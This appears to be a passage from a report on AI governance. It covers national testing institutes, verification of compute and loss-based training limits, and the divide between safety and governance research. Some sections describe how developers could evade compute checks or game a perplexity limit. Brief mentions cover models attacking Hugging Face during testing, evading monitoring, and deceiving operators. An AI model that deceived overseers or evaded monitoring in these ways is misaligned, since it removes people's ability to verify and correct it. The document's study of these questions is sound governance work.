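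The British government has started to seek some powers, proposing a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The bill has not yet become law. In his November statement, Burnham still only asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

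Giving the institute legal powers could make companies less cooperative. They currently give it information about how they develop models and let it test their internal monitors. If the institute became an inspector, their lawyers might advise them to provide only what the law requires. Most of the leading companies are also American, and might delay British releases rather than accept a test they disliked. However, a voluntary system is weakest when a company has something to hide, which is when testing matters most. One solution would be to give the powers to a regulator and keep the institute as its technical adviser, though companies might share less with the institute once they noticed that it passed everything on to the regulator.

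The Budget provided another £500 million, split among testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The testing money will let the government examine more models, but funding alone cannot oblige companies to provide them.

### The American centre and the June 2026 framework

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 and placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards. It is not a regulator, and most companies that follow its AI guidance do so voluntarily. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release.

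The British and American institutes worked closely together from the start. They signed a partnership in April 2024 and later that year jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its emphasis. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI became the industry's main contact in the government for voluntary testing. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. CAISI continued to work with the British institute, which had also been renamed. In July 2026 the two bodies published a test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was less skilled at hacking than the leading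 closed American models.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the US government could see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but companies may not be free to refuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

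Lawfare's description seems broadly right, though defenders of the word "voluntary" can point out that the government used a separate law against Anthropic and that OpenAI agreed to a request. A company that has watched a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to agree to whatever officials ask. The American arrangement has much of the force of a licence, but it lacks the protections of a proper licensing law, which normally specifies what an applicant must show, how long a decision may take and how to appeal.

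Outsiders also struggle to see how technical evidence affects these decisions. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) described the government's refusal to publish details of the framework. CAISI is in the same department that acted against Anthropic, but a different bureau administers export controls. The British report on GPT-6.2 Astra at least shows what the testers found. Without comparable information from the American government, outsiders cannot tell whether officials intervened because of a test result, a political judgement or both.

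### China: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the British institute's old and new names would normally be the same in Chinese. Chinese documents on *anquan* often group unreliable models, cyberattacks, forbidden political content and loss of control under one heading, and discuss technical and legal remedies together.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese national standards committee published in 2024, is a typical example of treating technical and governance measures as parts of one job. It separates risks that come from the technology itself, such as faulty models and poor data, from risks in how people use it. It then matches the risks with technical measures and with governance measures such as laws, supervision and training. An English-speaking reader might assign the two kinds of measures to different research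 fields.

The China AI Safety and Development Association began work publicly in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a network whose members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and a think tank belonging to the industry ministry. The association brings their work together and represents Chinese researchers in international discussions. It is not a ministry or regulator, but several of its members are state bodies or depend on state funding, so it is not independent in the way that MIRI or METR is.

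The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is a smaller research body with support from the city government. Its director, Zeng Yi, also works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has advised the United Nations on AI. The institute combines technical safety research with work on ethics and policy. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also worked on both subjects, but in separate groups.

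Members of the association also do technical work. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of the most capable models. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that developers should not cross. These closely resemble the alert thresholds and critical levels in Google's framework.

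The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has the power to block a product. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete the regulator's security assessment and registration process before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under technical requirements from 2024, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. When reviewers check a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The first category of unacceptable answer covers political offences such as undermining state power.

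These are real tests, with consequences that neither the British nor the American institute can impose. But they were designed mainly to control what chatbots tell people. A model could pass nearly all of them and still be able to break into a company's network, so strict approval before release does not necessarily mean strict control of catastrophic risks.

### Testers, rule-makers and the power to stop

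| | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the technical work | The AI Security Institute, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre | CAISI, mainly by agreement with companies | Members of the association; companies test their own services for registration |
| Who sets the rules | Ministers and Parliament | The president, Congress and federal departments, along with some states | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries, with detail from standards committees |
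| Who can stop a release | Nobody with a specific power over AI models | The Commerce Department, in some cases, through export controls | The Cyberspace Administration, for services offered to the public |

None of the three countries combines good technical work with the power to act on it. The British institute publishes detailed evidence and has the prime minister's attention, but it cannot make a company delay a release. American officials have shown they can, but they did not explain what evidence they used. China has the clearest procedure, but its compulsory tests mostly cover content. To combine these strengths, a country would need a tester that can demand access, a regulator that must respond publicly to the tester's findings, and tests for the most serious dangers.

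Rules would also need to apply before release. The American framework takes effect shortly before a model reaches the public, and the Chinese registration rules do not cover systems that a company uses only internally. The British committee listed controls on training and internal use among the missing powers. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any customer could use them, so checks on finished products alone would have come too late to prevent the attack.

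## Technical research done for the sake of governance

Lawmakers sometimes write rules for AI that nobody yet knows how to enforce. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared rules in the European Union, the United States and China with what engineers could do at the time, and found many such rules. For example, the EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission if it uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, but in 2024 there was no method for checking whether anyone was training a large model.

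Researchers who try to fill these gaps work on technical AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines this as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". It classifies the work as governance research because of its purpose, even though the methods come from computer science, engineering and mathematics. Research that directly makes AI systems safer is outside the definition unless it also supports governance. Some work does both. For example, making a model impossible to retrain for harmful purposes makes it safer and also gives a government the option of allowing its publication.

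### Three uses and a grid of problems

In the position paper, Reuel and colleagues describe three uses for technical expertise. It can inform priorities by showing lawmakers what AI can do and where it might cause harm. It can help put policies into practice by turning a general aim, such as "watch high-risk systems closely", into criteria that officials can apply. It can also help enforce compliance by showing whether a company has followed the rules.

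Their example of the second use comes from aviation. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the flight-control software later implicated in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The software was wrongly classed as low-risk, so it did not receive closer scrutiny. The law already provided for that scrutiny, but the regulator lacked the knowledge to apply it properly.

The longer paper sorts open problems by what someone is trying to do and which part of an AI system it concerns. Examples from the grid include:

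| | Data | Computing power | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find harmful or unlicensed material | Tell training from other uses of chips | Test abilities reliably | Measure effects on society |
| Access | Let outsiders study data without exposing private details | Give researchers enough computing power | Let outsiders examine a model | Let researchers see how people use a model |
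| Verification | Check what data a developer used | Check where chips are and what they run | Check claims about a model | Recognise AI-made content |
| Security | Stop people extracting training data | Make chips hard to tamper with | Prevent theft | Detect attacks |

Two more tasks apply to every column: turning policy goals into technical requirements, and monitoring how the AI industry is changing.

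Solving one problem in the grid can make another worse. LAION-5B, a public data set for training image models, consists of the web addresses of images. If its publishers delete the addresses of harmful images, anyone can find them by comparing the old and new lists. Reuel and colleagues therefore want a way to remove material without revealing the removal, but warn that it might also let developers change their data unnoticed.

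### A limit on training, from start to finish

Suppose a country requires a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule uses computation as a proxy for what the model could do, which is the country's real concern. Because the most capable AI needs a great deal of computing power, a United Nations brief (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for checking what developers are doing.

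The basic way to calculate a run's total operations is to multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieve 40 per cent of that, together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the limit in about 145 days.

The law first has to define which computation counts towards the limit. The EU's AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used to train a model, but lawmakers would still have to decide how to treat abandoned runs and the computation used to produce training data with another model. If they left out reinforcement learning, which usually comes after a model has learned to predict text, a developer could stay below the limit by doing more of its training at that stage.

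An inspector needs a register of chips, a record of what each chip did, and some evidence that does not come from the developer. Heim (2024) proposes using the companies that rent out computing power as intermediaries, because they deal directly with developers. These companies typically already collect high-level data about customers and their workloads. The proposal would help much less with a developer that owns its data centres, because that developer would be reporting on itself.

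A developer that wanted to cheat could disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model, or split the run among several accounts and suppliers. Four sites with 5,000 chips each would record only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations apiece, so an inspector who saw only one site would find nothing wrong. The developer could also use an undeclared data centre. Or it could find a more efficient training method and build an equally capable model below the limit, which would be legal but defeat the rule's purpose.

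| Question | Engineering | Law | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts towards the limit? | Add up work done on different kinds of chip | Define a training run | Agree on one definition |
| Where are the chips? | Identify and locate them | Make owners register them | Share records of sales across borders |
| What are the chips doing? | Recognise training without reading trade secrets | Give inspectors a right of entry | Decide whose inspectors may enter, and whether they may see military sites |
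| What happens after a violation? | Preserve the evidence | Set penalties and a right of appeal | Respond to a government that cheats |

Technical AI governance mainly contributes engineering. How much politics and security also matter depends on the rule. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects any detailed regulation of AI inside mobile devices, such as weapons, to face severe political difficulties, but thinks research now could make other agreements cheaper to verify and raise fewer security concerns.

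### What researchers can verify so far

One of the clearest recent results is about detecting disguised training runs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a sensor outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of the electric current that a graphics processor (GPU) drew. A program learned what permitted work looked like, meaning an idle chip or one running a finished model, and treated anything else as suspicious, so it needed no examples of cheating.

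The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of recording in which the chip was training a model, including when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Kimpson also tested a serious weakness in the method. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording what permitted work looks like, the program can learn to accept training as permitted and later miss it without any sign of a fault. False alarms are also a problem at scale. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,000 an hour. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, but inspectors would clearly need a way to combine readings from many chips.

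The experiment distinguishes training from other work but does not measure how much training took place, so it would be most useful under a complete ban on training at a site. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that a limit on training is arguably harder to verify than a complete ban, but would allow some training to continue.

Cryptography might help to check limits on the computing used to train AI. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that enforcement of today's computing thresholds depends on companies' own reports. They propose zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could in principle prove facts about a training run without handing over its code or data. However, a proof about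 one run cannot show that the developer did not carry out another elsewhere.

Another approach is to build the rule into the chip. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes hardware that would not run computations of a certain size unless its owner held a current licence. The designers were confident that some version was feasible, but several technical problems had to be solved before it would be secure enough. New hardware would not affect the chips that companies already own.

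Other researchers would rely more on accounting. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job, with its purpose and the chip-hours it used, and have auditors check the totals. In their illustration, a company that agreed to slow down cuts the share of its computing power used to make AI more capable from 66 to 20 per cent. They concede that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If the checks work, that would be accurate enough to confirm a cut of this size, but they have not yet been tested in a trial.

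Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs such disclosures. Without them, a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody was effectively monitoring. This applies even to rules that do not mention computing power, such as a required delay before a company's own staff may use a new model.

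None of these methods is ready to enforce a treaty. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, presents a first design for a complete system and invites readers to find its faults before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. David (in Somerville) (2026), a non-expert who used AI heavily for the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow data centres to reopen for permitted work. If that is right, the main benefit of this research is to make an agreement less expensive, and governments may be more willing to sign one if they can keep using the AI they already have.

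### Measuring the model instead of the computation

A limit on computation could miss the most important models even if it were perfectly enforced. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the licence rule above would not have applied to them. According to IT Home's *Anthropic says most Claude models this year were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026, in Chinese), Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

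Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that companies compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Companies would agree not to go past a certain level until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

To calculate the loss, testers look at the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

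loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it is the same measurement on another scale. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast. Tracking loss can therefore reveal an acceleration that a count of operations might miss.

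Losses per token need care to compare across companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the correct word a probability of one quarter. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39, while if the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its loss per token is 0.69, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models unfairly close to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for.

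Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage at which the model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

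Older OpenAI models show that a limit on loss can miss differences in capability. According to iFeng Tech's *Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit* (2026, in Chinese), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though o3 was more capable.

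Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities. The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and some evidence suggests that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

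Kaplan would therefore keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The three additions are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, as the wide range in METR's estimate for Anthropic showed.

### Who does this work and who pays for it

Technical AI governance research is spread across universities, think tanks and companies. The longer Reuel paper has 33 authors, who worked at about two dozen organisations, including Stanford, Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several think tanks and the AI companies Hugging Face and Cohere. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces the study of verification to a paper written shortly before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, by researchers from universities, think tanks, OpenAI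 and Google. Amodo is an engineering firm that works on verification, so it has an interest in the field's growth. In August 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described the engineers building verification technology as a small group.

Philanthropists pay for most of the work at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at MIRI's Technical Governance Team, and taxpayers fund government testing bodies. Companies pay for their own measurements, including the loss curves. Those curves are useful disclosures, but companies publish them voluntarily and can stop.

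Recruitment is also a problem, because many of the people best able to design checks on companies work for those companies. In the position paper, Reuel and colleagues cite American figures showing that fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs went to work for government, while more than 65 per cent went into the private sector.

### Whether easy measurements lead to the wrong rules

A common worry about this kind of research is that governments will regulate what engineers can measure instead of what matters most. Computing operations are easy to count, so laws set thresholds in operations, and Anthropic's best models can fall below them. Nobody has a way to measure whether AI is giving one company or government too much power. The tools can also do harm, since hardware that reveals a secret training run could let a government spy on people who use their chips for legitimate purposes.

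In the longer paper, Reuel and colleagues warn against relying on technical fixes for social problems, and write that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance. Some questions, such as how to include the countries that AI affects in decisions about it, may need mostly non-technical answers. Despite the warning, a minister could still choose the rule that is easiest to announce.

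A crude measurement can still be useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents, but it does not ban the models. These duties can reveal dangers that the count of operations cannot. A harmless model above the threshold then only undergoes some extra testing, though a dangerous model below it may escape these checks.

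A fixed limit is harder to defend in this way, because a mistake either blocks a harmless model or permits a dangerous one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company might exploit a perplexity limit. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. They also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds, which could lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends.

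They would still welcome a limit on perplexity, since it would slow development for a time and set a standard that others could improve. They expect people to notice the most blatant cheating. This is reasonable if someone outside the companies can inspect the training methods and change the rule when it stops working. They point out that Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would do this.

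## How separate the two kinds of research are, and whether they should be

Technical safety researchers and governance researchers mostly have different training and do different work, but many share employers, funders and career programmes. The best-known measurement of a divide is of a different one, between safety research and AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased hiring software and intrusive surveillance. Some critics think the safety of a system should never have been separated from its use.

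### How many people work on each

The usual headcounts come from Stephen McAleese, who estimated in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) that there were about 300 full-time-equivalent posts in technical safety and 100 in non-technical work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) raised the figures to about 600 and 500.

For the 2025 count, McAleese listed every organisation he could find and looked at its staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, but the final figure for each was "an intuitive guess". The non-technical list covers much more than governance research. Its largest entry, with 50 posts, is the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. The list also includes the campaign group PauseAI and the funder Open Philanthropy, so the number of governance researchers is well below 500.

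Non-technical work probably grew faster than technical work, but not as fast as the totals suggest. A rise from 100 to 500 in three years would be about 71 per cent a year, while McAleese's model of the 2025 data gives roughly 30 per cent. The difference is partly because the later count included more organisations. The model also leaves out growth inside organisations, because it assumes each has always had its present number of staff, so the true rate may lie between the two. The number of people listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar is better evidence of real growth, and it rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

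Readers found other faults in the count. One pointed out that it covers people at safety organisations, so it misses university researchers who work on safety without using the label, and many Chinese groups. This reader's own centre at Berkeley had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed. Broad institutes were overcounted. McAleese gave the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge 25 posts, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very powerful AI. The lists also treated companies inconsistently, counting governance staff at Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. The 2022 figures had similar problems, and one reader put the non-technical total that year at about 55 instead of 100.

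Six organisations appear in both of the 2025 lists:

| Organisation | Technical posts | Non-technical posts |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Epoch AI | 5 | 20 |
| Center for AI Safety | 5 | 5 |
| MIRI | 10, until 2024 | 5 |

Together they account for about 180 of the 1,100 posts, or one in six. The share would be higher if the non-technical list included Anthropic, which had 40 technical posts. But people with the same employer do not necessarily work together, and most people in either field work for an organisation that appears in only one list.

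### Where the money goes

The money is harder to divide between the two fields. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a hand-collected set of public records, lists governance grants of $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023, so governance had about 43 per cent of the total. The records are incomplete. For example, they show about $28 million in technical safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024, while Coefficient Giving, the same funder under its new name, gives a figure of $46 million in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

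Technical research has probably pulled ahead since then. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical safety grants to $157 million in 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building totalled $351 million in 2025 and should exceed $1 billion in 2026. These include a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which is almost nine times the total of all governance grants recorded for 2023.

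Coefficient Giving does not report a comparable total for governance in either document. *Announcing Trace* introduces a public database that covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding and lets users sort grants by subject. However, Manifund, the funding platform that runs it, warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that they may be wrong. The share of the 2026 money that goes to governance is therefore uncertain.

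Even an accurate figure for each field's share of funding would not show well how much attention the field gets. Technical researchers often need expensive computing power, and AI companies compete for them with very high salaries, whereas a governance researcher may need little more than an ordinary salary and a travel budget. A good deal of money also supports both fields at once. In the *Genealogy* data, field-building accounts for $326 million of the $764 million in grants since 2005, more than any research subject.

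The two fields depend heavily on the same funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, roughly 70 per cent of the giving it records for that year. Coefficient Giving supports both the Centre for the Governance of AI and alignment laboratories, so a change in its priorities could affect both fields at once.

### Who writes papers with whom

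In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for a divide between the two fields in published work. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

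They called a paper pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. Only 9.5 per cent of papers were mixed, and the rest were split almost equally between safety and ethics. They then labelled authors by their papers and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of co-author links were within one camp.

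This seems to conflict with their finding that 51 per cent of the authors on the map were mixed. The figure is high partly because one paper in the other camp is enough to make an author mixed. Someone with nine safety papers and one ethics paper counts, and so does a fairness researcher who once wrote about "validation", which is on the safety list. Some crossing is real, however. If authors had picked their papers at random from the whole collection, about 59 per cent of those with two papers would have been mixed, and a higher share of those with more papers. The actual authors preferred one camp, but many also published in the other.

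The 83.1 per cent figure also appears to have no separate category for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. These shares imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the camps. The 491 internal links are 83.1 per cent of the resulting 591. The calculation must therefore either omit mixed authors' links or assign each of those authors to a camp, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain which. If it omits them, the figure excludes half the authors, including many of those most likely to connect the two sides.

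Even so, 83 per cent is high. If pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen partners at random, only about half of their links would have been within their own group.

Roytburg and Miller also found the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of these chains. (The paper's summary gives the figure as 5 per cent of papers, but the results are for authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the camps is fragile because it depends on a few people.

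The study's own control test weakens this conclusion. When the researchers randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels in the same network, the top 5 per cent of authors still lay on 86.4 per cent of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors connecting everyone, which is common in science, and very little from a divide between safety and ethics.

The distances between researchers follow a similar pattern. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was lower still, at 15.0 per cent, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

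None of these figures measures how separate technical safety research is from governance research. Roytburg and Miller put "AI governance" and "AI regulation" on the ethics list, so a governance paper at one of these conferences would usually count as ethics. Much governance research never appears at a computer science conference, because researchers publish it as reports, law articles and replies to government consultations. A study of how separate technical safety and governance are would have to include those, along with less formal contact such as comments on drafts. Some papers span both fields, such as the survey of technical AI governance by Reuel and colleagues.

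### One community with two specialisms

The field's history helps explain why technical safety and governance may be closer to each other than either is to ethics. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community as a sociologist might. They trace it to overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good), the long-term future and existential risk. After examining web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, they argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

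The funder Coefficient Giving writes that it "jumpstarted" the AI safety field from 2015, when few other philanthropists took the subject seriously. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Its first group had five fellows, and it now trains about 100 people at a time. MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them in companies and government institutes. The Centre for the Governance of AI built up the field of AI governance in a similar way, also with money from Coefficient Giving.

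This funder also chose which part of governance to support. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* noted that relatively few people working on AI governance shared the organisation's focus on AI that could transform the world. Scholars who study police use of facial recognition or data labellers' working conditions also research AI governance, but they generally have other funders, conferences and journals. The governance research that grew up beside technical safety therefore covers only part of what many lawyers and sociologists would count as the subject.

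Ahmed and colleagues' findings do not show that the community's beliefs are false. A close group with one main funder can be right, and in 2015 hardly anyone else was willing to pay for this work. But the group's members may share blind spots, and a researcher who doubts the main assumptions may have trouble getting a grant. Government money has made the field somewhat less dependent on that funder. The *Genealogy* counts $159 million for the UK's institute and $74 million for a British programme on provably safe AI. However, Coefficient Giving expects to commit more in 2026 alone than all the grants in that data set combined, so the dependence is likely to increase again.

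### The argument that the division is a mistake

The Oxford researchers accepted that safety is a technical problem but argued that solving it would not be enough. More radical critics deny that anyone can solve it separately and deploy the result later. They argue that an AI system's safety depends on who uses it, which organisation runs it and whom it affects, and that much of this is unknown when engineers design the model.

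Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the first part of this argument in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A bank and a criminal trying to steal passwords might both ask a chatbot for the same polite email telling customers to check their accounts. The criminal's email is harmful because of its link and its recipients, and the chatbot may have access to neither. A model that refused every such request would be useless to the bank. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want more of the defence to come from outside the model, for instance from email filters that can examine the link.

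*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 agenda whose first author was Dario Amodei, divided accidents into five technical problems, such as systems that find loopholes in their objectives and systems that fail in unfamiliar surroundings. In a reply subtitled *Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared this list with real accidents. They found that its vocabulary covered some of what went wrong, but that explaining why safety measures work or fail in practice requires a broader account that includes the people and institutions around the machine. The Uber crash described earlier illustrates this, since better vision would not have helped while the emergency brake was off.

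The third part of the argument concerns the people an AI system affects. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues use "sociotechnical" for research that treats an AI system as part of a larger system that includes people and institutions. They discuss how to combine many people's preferences into an objective that a developer can write in code. Mathematics can help combine the preferences, but it cannot settle who should have a say or how to measure what they want. A developer has to answer both questions, deliberately or not, whenever it trains a model on people's ratings. On this view, the technical work already involves a choice about power before any regulator looks at the finished product.

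The agenda's 15 proposals include experiments on which kinds of public deliberation lead to lasting agreement, studies of AI accidents in their social setting, and a requirement for developers to hear from a wide range of affected people before deployment. The agenda came out of meetings between researchers from different camps, and its authors include people known for technical safety work, such as Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger. Although the group wanted specialists to work together more, it still found it useful to sort the proposals by the kind of work each mainly involved, under headings for governance, understanding AI systems and social effects.

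The critics are right that no model is safe in every setting, and that a laboratory cannot decide on its own what everyone should count as safe. Their argument is weaker when applied to misalignment. A model that deceives its operators or ignores its instructions is dangerous in both a bank and a hospital, and an email filter does not protect against it. The phishing example also works best for a chatbot that writes one message. An AI agent that collects the addresses, builds the fake website and sends the emails has access to most of the context, so it makes more sense to expect the model to refuse.

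### The case for specialising

Few people can both study how a neural network works inside and draft a treaty. Each kind of research takes years to learn, and the two are published in different places and lead to different jobs. A computer scientist who spends half the week on law may do both badly, and a university department may not know how to judge the result. The Future of Humanity Institute had this problem when it tried to hire people from disciplines outside philosophy.

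A narrow question can also be easier to make progress on. The five problems of 2016 left out a great deal, but they gave engineers something to test, and later work on overseeing and controlling AI systems grew from that agenda. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint that calls for justice or inclusion in AI ethics are often too general for an engineer to act on. They also report the complaint from the other side, that talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. But a specific target helps only if it is the right one, and companies can make steady progress on a benchmark that has little to do with the harm people care about.

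Specialists can still work in the same organisation. FAR.AI, a technical safety institute, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it would set up a technical governance division to turn research results into policy proposals with government institutes and think tanks. It also planned to expand its technical staff from 15 to more than 30. This keeps the skills separate and makes one team responsible for connecting them. MIRI's governance team and the UK institute work in a similar way.

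Roytburg and Miller propose tests that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats different groups of people fairly. They also suggest that safety researchers' tools for looking inside models could help to find hidden bias. Sharing tools seems the more promising idea because it saves work for both groups of researchers. If a model failed a combined test, the result might not show which of two quite different problems it had.

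Specialisation seems the better default for most research. The exceptions are questions that neither side can state properly alone, such as what a safety test must show before a government relies on it, or whose ratings should shape a model's behaviour. Mixed teams should work on these from the start, because a governance researcher who joins after the engineers have chosen what to measure can do little more than comment on that choice.

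### Evidence that could decide the question

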